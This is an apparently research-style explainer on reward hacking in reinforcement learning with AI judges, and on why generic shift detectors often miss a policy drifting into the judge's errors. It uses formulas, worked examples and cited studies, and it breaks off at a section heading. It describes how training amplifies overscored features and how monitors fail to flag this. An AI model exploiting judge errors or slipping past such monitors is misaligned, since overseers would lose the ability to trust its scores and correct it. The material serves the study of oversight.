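# Why generic shift detectors miss exploits of an AI judge by a policy trained against it

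## What is being monitored when an AI judge trains a policy?

Reinforcement learning improves a language model by having it try out answers and scoring each one. One run can involve hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so a second AI system, called the judge, often supplies the scores. The model being trained is called the policy. For any prompt, it amounts to a probability distribution over possible responses.

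Judges come in two common forms. A reward model is a network that developers fit to human comparisons of answers, and it outputs a number. A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives an answer and instructions for grading it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats the two as the same mathematical arrangement with different sources of error. A reward model reduces many people's varied preferences to one number, while a prompted judge inherits the blind spots of the model behind it. In both cases somebody has to check the judge against people, usually before training and on answers the policy gave at that point.

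### The training loop

Developers begin with a starting policy, usually a model already tuned on examples of good answers. They sample responses from it and ask people to rate or compare them. The calibration set is the human-labelled responses that developers use to estimate the judge's accuracy. A reward model also requires a separate batch of human-labelled responses for training, while a prompted judge requires only the calibration set.

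To check the judge, the team runs it on the calibration set and compares its output with the human labels. They report either how often the judge picks the answer that people picked or how far its scores are from the human scores on average. If the result is good enough, training starts.

During training the policy writes a response, the judge scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This repeats many thousands of times. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual objective, which in simplified notation is

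E[J(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here J(y) is the judge's score for response y, π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting policy. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty on that divergence. The penalty keeps the policy near the responses that people labelled. It slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because training still favors any change that raises the score by more than it raises the penalty.

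So the outputs drift away from the calibration set. Ackermann and colleagues show why more labels on the starting policy's responses would not solve this. Even with unlimited labels, fitting produces the reward model that is best for those responses. A different reward model will generally be best for a later policy's responses, and the two are certain to coincide only at the first training step. This argument assumes that no reward model of the chosen design can reproduce human judgement exactly, which seems safe. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the reward model ranked samples accurately near the starting policy but quickly became inaccurate as the policy moved. The true reward rose at first and then fell. Their experiments on real language models point the same way, though these used a larger reward model, or in one check a small commercial language model, in place of human raters.

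The pattern predates chatbots. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces an experiment on Atari video games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score according to the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. Monitoring is a problem for chatbots because, unlike these games, they have no true score to plot next to the learned one.

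### Judge error and the error region

Let H(y) be the score that careful human raters would give to response y, on the same scale as the judge's. The judge error is the difference:

b(y) = J(y) − H(y)

A positive value means that the judge scores the response too high. (Wang and colleagues use the same quantity with the opposite sign and call it the proxy gap.)

Two answers might have the same content, with one written in plain paragraphs and the other formatted with headers and bullet points. People give both a 6, but the judge gives the plain answer a 6 and the formatted one an 8. Judge error, the judge's score minus the human score, is 0 for the plain answer and 2 for the formatted one. The error region is the set of responses that the judge overscores by more than a threshold the team chooses. With a threshold of 1.5 points, the formatted answer is in the region. If training makes headers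 and bullets more common because they earn those two extra points, the formatting has become an exploit, meaning a feature that raises the judge's score without raising human-rated quality and that training has made more frequent.

The numbers in this example are invented, but real AI judges make this kind of error. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave language models pairs of answers that differed in formatting but not in content. On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators chose the version with markdown formatting (the markup behind headers and bullets) 57% of the time on average, while four of five AI judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate at 53%. The study was small and the judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact gap should not be given much weight.

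Formatting also shows why the definition needs H(y), because people often like lists too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs per feature. Across five features, the AI verdict conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. For list structure, reward models disagreed with people only about 15% of the time, compared with more than 50% for vagueness and for needless jargon. A judge that rewards lists where readers want them is not making an error, so the same feature can lie inside the error region for one kind of prompt and outside it for another.

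Judge error can also be negative. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) reports that inserting stock phrases into answers lowered the judge's scores by 0.57 to 1.56 points, depending on the type of phrase. Human ratings of the same answers stayed within a margin of 0.30 points on a five-point scale. Negative errors make the judge less accurate, but training against the judge tends to steer the policy away from the phrases that trigger them, while it can amplify positive errors.

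### How far the accuracy estimate reaches

A judge's accuracy on a calibration set is an average over responses, weighted by how likely the starting policy was to produce each one. The judge's mean error under a policy π is the sum over all responses y of π(y) · b(y), where b(y) is the judge's error on response y. Training against a fixed judge changes the weights π(y) but not b.

Suppose the judge gives an 8 to a hundred responses in the calibration set. Ninety-five deserve it, and five are 6s with attractive formatting. An 8 from this judge then corresponds to an average human score of 7.9, which most teams would accept. Now suppose that training raises the share of attractively formatted 6s to half of the responses the judge scores as 8. The average human score for these responses falls to 7.0, and the average error rises from 0.1 to 1.0, even though the judge hasn't changed. The original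 hundred labels were correct, but they described a mixture of responses that the policy no longer produces.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this the reward-model generalization gap, which is the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the responses behind its training data and on the optimized policy's responses. The same difficulty arises when teams evaluate finished models. A team that calibrates a judge once and reuses the result for other models assumes that the judge errs in the same way on all of them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that even moderate departures from this assumption distort the estimates, and that they distort comparisons between models more than single scores. A training run is a series of such comparisons, because each checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) is in effect a new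 model that the team hopes is better than the last.

The direct remedy is to label some of the new outputs. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use a small labelled sample from one policy to fit a function that converts judge scores into expected quality labels. For each new policy, they label another small sample and test whether the labels match the predictions on average. In their benchmark of 4,961 chatbot prompts, the labels matched the predictions for a near-copy of the original policy, a policy running on a stronger model and one with a different prompt. They did not match for a policy designed to be unhelpful, whose labels came out 0.31 lower than predicted. The quality labels came from GPT-5, not people, so the results support the logic of the test more than they establish how well any judge agrees with humans. None of the policies had been trained against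 the judge.

This kind of test needs fresh labels for every policy it examines. In training, the policy changes with every update, and labels on one checkpoint describe only that checkpoint. Ackermann and colleagues call collecting new human comparisons "both costly and time-consuming", and even their small summarization runs used 200,000 to 300,000 samples. So teams collect calibration labels in advance and keep them fixed as new outputs arrive, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes.

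An alarm that needs no new labels is therefore appealing. The old outputs are on file and new ones take little effort to generate, so a program can compare them at every checkpoint and request human ratings only when they differ. Leike and colleagues suggested something close to this in 2018. They wrote that, without a principled way to keep a reward model accurate on unfamiliar inputs, one could detect such inputs and defer to a human operator. However, they listed unfamiliar inputs and the exploitation of loopholes in the reward as separate challenges, and offered detection as a response to the first. Using it against the second needs its own justification.

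### Ordinary drift and drift from training

Outputs can change for reasons unrelated to the judge, such as users bringing new topics, a product launching in another country, or students arriving in September. This ordinary drift enters mainly through the prompts, and it can make a judge less accurate. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many reward models get worse when questions come from a new domain or a new level of difficulty. But new users do not choose their questions according to what the judge overrates, so ordinary drift may or may not move outputs into the region where the judge makes errors.

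Training against the judge changes the responses even when the prompts stay the same, and the judge's scores set the direction of the change. Landesberg and Narayan similarly reserve "distribution shift" for changed prompts and use "transport failure" for when a policy produces new kinds of responses to identical prompts and the judge's bias interacts with them. Much of the change in training is welcome, because a policy that gains score mostly gets better if the judge is right about most things. The harmful part is the shift towards responses with high b(y), which is mixed in with the improvements.

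OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how hard it can be to tell which sort of drift has occurred. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the company found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. A "Nerdy" personality setting that accounted for 2.5% of responses produced 66.7% of the uses of the word, whereas an internet fashion should have spread it fairly evenly. Investigators then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. During training, "goblin" also became more common in samples without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate as in samples with it.

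The case shows that a reward signal can spread a small verbal feature through a model family for months. It is less clear whether this was judge error in the strict sense, because OpenAI does not say whether an AI judge produced the signal and gives no human quality ratings for answers with and without goblins.

### Two ways an alarm can fail

An alarm can stay silent when the judge has become wrong. The team then keeps training and may release the model, and the judge's scores give no warning because they keep rising. The metrics that engineers usually watch did not reveal the goblins. OpenAI credits users and employees with noticing them, and contrasts them with bugs that show up as a collapsing evaluation or a spike in a training metric. A silent alarm is also easy to mistake for evidence that the judge is still accurate. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) proposes a test that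 can reject a judge but cannot certify one, and says that nobody should present a judge as approved merely because the test did not reject it. The same caution applies to an alarm on outputs.

An alarm can also sound when the judge is still accurate. In Landesberg and Narayan's benchmark, only 19% to 49% of the original policy's responses fell, by their measure of overlap, in the range typical of the policies that differed from it in substance. An alarm for any change in the outputs could reasonably have sounded for all of these policies, but the judge's calibration failed only for the unhelpful one. The problem is worse in training, which is meant to change the outputs. A sensitive enough alarm will sound at checkpoint after checkpoint of a healthy run. The team then either pays each time for human labels it had hoped to avoid buying or starts ignoring the alarm.

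Moving an alarm's threshold trades missed exploits against false alarms. Comparing larger samples of outputs makes a change easier to detect, but without labels it adds no information about whether the change has made the judge less accurate.

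## How do generic shift detectors decide that outputs have changed?

A generic shift detector tests for any change in a policy's outputs and is built without reference to what the judge rewards. It usually runs a two-sample test, which compares two samples of responses to the same prompts, one from the calibration set and one from the current policy. The test assumes that both samples come from the same distribution and rejects that assumption if they differ by more than chance would usually produce.

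Most of these tests work on numbers, so the team first converts each response into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the text. Embeddings are usually built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Each pile of responses becomes a set of points, and the detectors differ in how they compare the two sets.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, is a distance between two samples computed from pairwise similarities. The standard account is by Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*. It requires a kernel, which is a function k(a, b) that gives the similarity of two points. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(a − b)²/2σ²). It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth σ sets how quickly it falls. The estimate is then

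MMD² = (average similarity of two old responses) + (average similarity of two new responses) − 2 × (average similarity of an old and a new response)

If nothing has changed, old responses are on average as similar to new ones as to each other, and the terms cancel.

Suppose a team represents each response only by its length in hundreds of words. Three old responses have lengths 1, 2 and 3, and three new ones have lengths 4, 5 and 6. With a bandwidth of 1, two points have similarity 0.61 if they are one unit apart, 0.14 if two apart, 0.01 if three apart and almost 0 beyond that. The three pairs of old responses have similarities 0.61, 0.61 and 0.14, which average 0.45. The three new pairs have the same average. Of the nine pairs that mix old and new, one is one unit apart, two are two apart, three are three apart and three are further apart, so their average similarity is 0.10. MMD² is therefore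 0.45 + 0.45 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.70.

An MMD² of 0.70 is hard to interpret by itself because the value depends on the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of 10, the same six points give 0.08. To find out whether a value is large, the team runs a permutation test, which shuffles the six responses, splits them into two groups of three and computes MMD² again. There are 20 ways to choose which three count as old. Splitting them into 1, 3, 5 and 2, 4, 6 gives −0.50 (the estimate can be negative because it leaves out each point's similarity to itself). Only the real split and the same split with old and new swapped reach 0.70. The p-value is the share of splits that score at least as high as the real one, here 2/20 or 0.10.

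The usual cut-off is 0.05, so the test does not report a change, even though every new response is longer than every old one. With only three responses in each group, it could never report a change, however far apart the groups were. There are far too many ways to divide real samples into two groups to list them all, so programs try a random selection.

Shuffling gives reliable p-values only when the responses are independent of one another. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, studied images altered to fool a classifier. When their data included four altered copies of each image, one MMD test exceeded its intended 5% false alarm rate. The same problem can occur when a team samples several responses to each prompt. Shuffling the old and new labels only within each prompt avoids it.

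### The discriminator test

A discriminator test trains a classifier to tell old outputs from new ones and checks whether it beats chance. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The team labels old responses 0 and new ones 1, mixes them, and holds some out. It trains the classifier on the rest and measures accuracy on the held-out responses, because a classifier can memorize its training examples even when there is no real difference between old and new outputs.

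If the two distributions are the same, the classifier can only guess, and its number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in coin flips. With 200 held-out responses, an accuracy above about 56% would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. Holding out more responses lowers that threshold but leaves fewer for training, and a classifier trained on too few may miss a subtle difference.

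The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real change. In one text experiment, Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared tests on how well they distinguished conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning. A test based on a small neural network had a power of 1.00, compared with about 0.91 for a standard MMD test. Papers on different subjects use different vocabulary, so this was easier than detecting a change in how a chatbot words the same advice.

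Engineers can also get some explanation for the alarm by reading the responses that the discriminator most confidently labelled as new. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses one language model to read about 20 pairs of responses from two versions of a model and propose a difference in plain words. A second language model scores held-out responses by how well they fit the description, without being told which version wrote them. The method keeps the description if the two versions' scores differ by more than chance allows. This tells engineers what changed, but a person still has to decide whether the change matters.

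### Outlier scores and KL divergence

An outlier score measures how unusual a single response is. The best-known is the Mahalanobis distance, named after the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis. The team computes the average μ of the old embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how widely they spread in each direction and how the directions vary together. For a new embedding z, the squared distance is

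d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If old responses average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, a 500-word response has a distance of 2. In many dimensions, the formula adjusts for how much old responses varied in each direction, so a small step in a direction where they hardly varied can count for more than a large step where they varied a lot. The team might set the cut-off at the distance that 99% of a separate batch of old responses fall below, then track how many new responses exceed it.

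This can catch a handful of bizarre outputs that barely move an average over the whole sample, but it is weak at detecting changes in how common each kind of output is. In the earlier example, training made overscored, attractively formatted answers far more common, but none of them need be an outlier, because the calibration set already contained answers like them. MMD and discriminator tests compare the mixtures, so they may detect the change.

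KL divergence, also used as the penalty in the training objective, is computed from the probabilities that the current policy π and the starting policy π₀ assign to responses, so it requires no embeddings or stored outputs. The team doing the training has access to both sets of probabilities. The team samples responses from π and, for each one, subtracts its log probability under π₀ from its log probability under π. For a language model, each log probability is a sum over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the response. The average difference estimates KL(π ‖ π₀).

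Suppose the starting policy opened half its answers with a greeting, the current one always does, and nothing else has changed. Each answer the current policy gives is twice as probable as it was under the starting policy, so the KL divergence is the natural log of 2, or 0.69 nats. It would also be 0.69 if the policy had dropped the greeting entirely, because KL divergence doesn't measure the direction of a change.

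KL also works poorly as a yes-or-no test, because it is zero only when the two policies are identical, and in practice the first training update makes them differ. So teams track how large it is and set a limit, which they have to choose on non-statistical grounds.

### Guarantees in principle and power in practice

Gretton and colleagues prove that, for a class of kernels that includes the Gaussian, the true MMD between two distributions is zero only if the distributions are the same. (The proof assumes that the points lie in a bounded region, a mild restriction here.) They also prove that the test is consistent, meaning that its chance of missing any fixed difference shrinks to zero as the samples grow, while the false-alarm rate stays where the team set it.

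The kernel affects which differences the test can detect. Gretton and colleagues mention a polynomial kernel of degree two that cannot separate distributions with the same mean and variance but different tails. The guarantee also covers only the points that go into the test, so when those points are embeddings, it does not cover differences that the embedding discards.

No test is guaranteed to find every difference with a fixed amount of data, as a construction by Gretton and colleagues shows. In a version adapted to this setting, a team compares 1,000 old outputs with 1,000 new ones. The new policy no longer composes answers but picks them at random from a bank of one million that the starting policy once wrote. This is an enormous change, since every answer outside the bank has become impossible. But more often than not, 1,000 draws from the bank contain no repeats, and then they look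 exactly like 1,000 fresh answers from the starting policy, so no test can tell them apart, whatever its kernel.

Few real policies behave like this, but even with ordinary text, a test that is guaranteed to work with unlimited data can fail on a small sample. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, discuss a kernel that gives two responses a similarity of 1 if they match word for word and 0 otherwise. With unlimited data, it detects any difference. But in a few hundred long answers, there may be no two the same, so every similarity is 0 and the test can't detect a difference. Gao and colleagues found that a cruder kernel, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token, was much more sensitive in small samples. It misses some differences however much data it gets, because it ignores how tokens at different positions depend on each other.

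The ideal MMD can find any difference, but that is little evidence of how well a monitoring system will detect changes. To judge that, someone has to measure the system's power on the kinds of change that matter, with the samples and representation it will use.

### *Failing Loudly* and the choice of representation

The best-known measurements of this sort come from image classification. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered the test sets of two standard image collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They added noise to images, rotated, moved and enlarged them, removed examples of one class, and combined some of these changes. They varied the strength of the change, the share of images affected (10%, 50% or all), and the sample size (10 to 10,000 images).

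For each shift they compared several representations, including raw pixels, two simple linear compressions, and the outputs of a classifier already trained to label the images. Others were the codes of autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a short vector and then rebuild it. On most representations they ran both MMD and a simpler procedure, which tests each number in the vector separately and applies a stricter cut-off to allow for the many tests. They also ran a discriminator. The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each of four combinations detected.

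| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, separate tests | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Trained classifier's class probabilities, separate tests | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Discriminator | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Separate tests on each of the trained classifier's class probabilities did best overall, but the advantage depended on the test. When Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD on the same probabilities, it found only 50% of shifts at 1,000 images, and MMD did better with the untrained autoencoder. The discriminator did badly with small samples but largely caught up with larger ones.

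The size of the shift mattered more than any of these factors. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. Even with 10,000 images, it detected only about half of the small ones. Shifts that affected a tenth of the images were also hard to detect, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may suit those cases better.

The methods also detected a shift that nobody had introduced, between the official training and test sets of MNIST, which are supposed to be a random split. On inspection, the 6s in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. The difference was real but did not reduce the classifier's accuracy.

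Only one shift in this study was optimized. It altered images pixel by pixel in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. The best method caught this shift 43% of the time with 100 images and 90% with 10,000. But the alteration was a single step aimed at the classifier's answers, and it was not designed to evade the detector. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that any compression maps many different inputs to the same vector, so it is easy to construct a shift that leaves the compressed data unchanged. They guess that such shifts are very rare without an adversary, and they do not offer their methods as a defence against one.

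That guess doesn't clearly apply to a policy in training. The policy isn't an adversary in their sense, because it isn't rewarded for evading the detector. But its changes aren't accidental either, because training selects them for their effect on the judge, and there is no reason to assume that they resemble noise or rotation.

### Black-box shift detection

Black-box shift detection, which tests a classifier's outputs instead of its inputs, comes from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018). The paper gives the example of a model that reads chest X-rays and diagnoses pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients for months, then in 5% during one week in January. Since the model is the same, the patients must have changed. Comparing diagnoses is also far easier than comparing X-rays, because two-sample tests lose power quickly as the number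 of dimensions grows.

Their theorem assumes label shift, which means that the share of patients with pneumonia may change, but pneumonia patients must look the same on X-rays as they did before, and so must healthy ones. The model's error rates for each group then stay fixed. If the old data include every class and the model separates the classes at all well, the mix of predictions changes if and only if the true mix does, and one can work out the true shares from the predictions.

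*Failing Loudly* found that the method detects many changes that violate the label-shift assumption, but without that assumption, a detected change doesn't necessarily mean that the share of good answers has changed. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of poor ones, and half of a policy's answers are good. The judge accepts 50% of them overall. If training raises the share of good answers to 75%, acceptance rises to 70%. Acceptance also rises to 70% if the share of good answers stays at half but the policy learns a formatting style that gets 50% of its poor answers accepted. The test responds identically in both cases, and a calculation that assumes label shift would wrongly report an improvement in the second.

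A team can interpret a detector's alarm only if poor answers keep looking the same to the judge, and an exploit by definition changes how they look. A more basic problem is that training is meant to raise the judge's scores, so a test for changes in those scores should trigger an alarm in any run that is working.

### Monitoring text in practice

Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, describe how Fiddler, a monitoring vendor that employs most of them, detects drift in text. Its system embeds a baseline set of texts and groups the embeddings into clusters. It then assigns each incoming text to the nearest cluster and compares the share of texts in each cluster with the baseline, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a relative of KL divergence. The customer chooses how much divergence triggers an alert.

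In their experiments, embeddings from OpenAI's models and Google's Universal Sentence Encoder responded well to drift, while an older method based on single words responded poorly. Using more than six to ten clusters helped little. The drift was mostly in subject matter, such as more posts about science or religion, and a handful of clusters suits that kind of change. But a plain answer and a formatted version of it could easily fall in the same cluster, and then switching from one to the other would not change the histogram.

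Gupta and colleagues also report on a deployment at an online design platform, where the system monitored 1.3 million search queries over two and a half months. It flagged a lasting rise in the fifth week. Most of the rise came from one cluster of queries that were gibberish or not in English, and the cause was a change in how the company's software processed them. The detection was useful, but the change was not produced by an optimizer.

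Tests on language model outputs have been developed mainly for a different purpose. Many businesses rent models through an API, a connection to a provider's servers, and want to know whether the provider has altered the model without telling them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied MMD with their token-matching kernel to this problem. With about ten responses to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77% against models that had been compressed to save money or watermarked to make their text traceable. Power varied widely, however. For one form of compression, it was 79% on Llama-3 8B and 8% on its close successor, Llama-3.1 8B, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

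*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later tried the same test on smaller compressed models, with less encouraging results. The test's power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, about what false alarms alone would produce. The paper also found large MMD values between copies of the same model at different providers, apparently because the providers ran it on different software. Anyone who stores calibration outputs and later upgrades the software that generates text could get an alarm for the same reason.

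Other audits change what goes into the comparison. *You've Changed* (2025) measures psycholinguistic features of generated text and tests each for a change in its distribution. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) turns a model's randomness down to the minimum and reports a change when one version produces a token that the other never does. *AgentProv* (2026) applies MMD to an AI agent's choice of tools rather than its wording. Because there are few tools to choose from, exact matches are common, and the kernel that failed on long answers becomes practical.

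In the result closest to the monitoring problem, Gao, Liang and Guestrin fine-tuned Llama-3 8B (trained it further on new examples) at a low learning rate and tested saved checkpoints against the original. The test detected the change more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia. The researchers did not train against a judge, but reinforcement learning runs are often much longer than 42 steps, so a test this sensitive would probably flag nearly every checkpoint.

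The size of a detected shift helps only a little in deciding which checkpoints to worry about. In a comparison of providers' versions of the same models on a coding benchmark, differences in MMD accounted for about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. In several cases the outputs differed greatly but the accuracies were nearly equal, often because both versions failed almost every problem in different ways.

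## How does optimization carry a policy into the judge's errors?

Training against a judge favors whatever the judge scores highly, including responses it overrates. The training objective shows how strong this effect can be.

### The policy that maximizes the objective

The objective is the judge's average score minus the KL penalty:

E[J(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

A few lines of algebra identify the policy that maximizes it. Give each response a weight equal to its starting probability times an exponential function of its score, π₀(y) · exp(J(y)/β), and let Z be the sum of these weights over all responses. Dividing by Z turns the weights into probabilities:

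π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(J(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives J(y) = β · [log π*(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z]. Substituting this into the objective makes the π₀ terms cancel, which leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first part is the same for every policy. The second contains a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof for rewards in general. Physicists have long known the formula as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

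Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The starting policy is the prior, the judge's score is the evidence, and β sets how much the evidence counts. On this reading, a judge error is false evidence. Since J(y) = H(y) + b(y), the formula splits into

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(H(y)/β) · exp(b(y)/β)

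where ∝ means "is proportional to". Half a point of judge error raises a response's probability by exactly as much as half a point of real quality.

The formula describes where the objective pushes a policy, but it does not predict where a particular run ends, because training may stop well short of π*.

### Why this differs from random drift

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives an exact expression for how much this reweighting changes any behavior. (Sycophancy is a model's habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right.) For judge error, the expression becomes

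change in average error = Cov(b, exp(J/β)) / E[exp(J/β)]

where the covariance and the average both run over the starting policy's responses. The covariance is positive when overscored responses tend to be high-scoring ones. They usually are, because the error is part of the score. An exception would be a judge that overrates only very poor answers, which still end up with low scores.

Random drift also makes some responses more common and others rarer. But if those changes are unrelated to b, their covariance with b is zero, and the judge is as accurate on average as before.

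The expression also shows why a judge's average scores can mislead. Suppose a judge gives every candid answer a 6. It gives 90% of sycophantic answers a 4, but the other 10% fool it and get a 9. Sycophantic answers then average 4.5, so a calibration check would show that the judge penalizes sycophancy. Under weak optimization, with β = 5, the odds of a sycophantic answer (its share divided by the share of all other answers) fall by about a fifth. With β = 1 the odds double, and with β = 0.5 they rise 40-fold, because lowering β makes the exponential steeper and gives the few 9s nearly all the weight. The judge could therefore suppress a behavior early in a run and spread it later.

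### How a rare feature becomes common

Now take a feature that adds a bonus Δ to the judge's score and suppose that responses with and without it are otherwise scored alike. Every response with the feature then gets an extra factor of exp(Δ/β) in its weight. Adding up the weights on each side gives

new odds of the feature = old odds × exp(Δ/β)

Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's responses have the feature, so its odds are 1 to 999, and the judge scores those responses half a point too high. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is exp(5), or about 148. The new odds are 148 to 999, a share of about 13%. With β = 0.05, the multiplier is exp(10), or about 22,000, and the share is about 96%. The last column of the table gives the KL divergence if nothing else about the responses changes.

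| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of responses with the feature | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 1.2% | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 13% | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 22,026 | 96% | 6.4 |

The penalty does not prevent this because the bonus outweighs it. In the last row, the feature raises the average score by 0.48 points, while the penalty is 0.05 × 6.4, or 0.32 points. The result depends only on the ratio of Δ to β, so a β that looks large enough for one judge can be much too small for another whose scores spread more widely.

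*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* points out that a behavior changes little if the starting policy almost always or almost never shows it. A rare behavior therefore stays rare under weak optimization, as in the first row, but in the lower rows the exponential outweighs the small starting share. A feature with zero starting probability would stay at zero, but language models usually give almost any text some tiny probability.

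Starting shares also help explain why exploits can spread before real improvements do. Suppose the judge correctly gives a brilliant answer the same half-point bonus, but the starting policy writes one once in a million attempts. With β = 0.1, brilliant answers rise to about 0.015% of responses, while the overrated feature reaches 13%. Wang and colleagues similarly argue in their survey that surface features are easier for a policy to produce than better reasoning.

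Without any penalty, β is zero and the multiplier has no limit. Korbak and colleagues show that the ideal policy then produces only the highest-scoring response, or several if they tie. This would happen even with a perfect judge, but an imperfect judge may have given that response the highest score by mistake.

The word "goblin" became 2.75 times as frequent in ChatGPT's answers as it had been. As a rough estimate, the formula implies that such an increase in a rare feature requires a bonus about equal to β, since exp(1) is 2.72. If β had been 0.1, an average preference of a tenth of a point would have been enough. OpenAI has not published the numbers needed to check this, and the word's spread through later training data may have contributed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the company removed the faulty reward signal and retired the "Nerdy" personality.

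### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection optimizes against a judge without training the policy. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the judge scores them all, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Some teams use this method to answer users. The developers of Llama 2 also trained the model further on the selected responses.

Suppose again that 0.1% of responses have a feature, and that the judge overrates it so much that any response with it beats any response without it. The selected response lacks the feature only if all n candidates lack it, so

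share of selected responses with the feature = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

This is about 1% for n = 10, 10% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. The calculation doesn't depend on the quality of the responses, so if every response with the feature were useless, 63% of the responses selected at n = 1,000 would be useless.

The KL divergence of best-of-n selection has a simple upper limit. Give each response a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher. For an ordinary response, all ranks are equally likely. The highest of n ranks has density n · uⁿ⁻¹, which concentrates near 1. The KL divergence between the two is the average of log(n · uⁿ⁻¹) over selected responses. The average of log u for these responses is −1/n, so the total is

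log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is about 5.9 nats for a whole response. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, although earlier papers had treated it as exact. For a model with two equally likely outputs, for example, the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The bound is close when every response is very improbable, as is typical of long answers. In the example above, the increase in the feature from 0.1% to 63% accounts for at least 3.7 of the 5.9 nats.

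### What a detector has to work with

A rise from 0.1% to 13% or 63% is a large change in how often a feature appears. If a shift detector misses it, the cause must be how the team represents the outputs or how the detector tests them.

Suppose a team compares 100 old responses with 100 new ones after the feature has risen to 13% of responses. Someone who knew what to look for would typically find it in none of the old responses and about 13 of the new ones. A gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

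A discriminator that already recognizes this feature and relies on nothing else would label the 13 responses with the feature as new and the rest as old. It would get 113 of the same 200 responses right, an accuracy of 56.5%, which is right at the threshold for reporting a change. Since the number of responses with the feature varies from sample to sample, the test would miss the change about half the time. Accuracy counts all 200 responses equally, so the 187 without the feature dilute the evidence from the 13 that have it. A discriminator that first had to learn to recognize the feature would do worse.

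At a share of 63%, the same discriminator would be correct about 82% of the time and would easily detect the change. At 1.2%, the share for β = 0.2, even counting the feature directly would usually fail with samples this small. So the argument applies to exploits that have spread widely, but it does not show that a detector could have caught them when they first appeared.

### Overoptimization scaling laws

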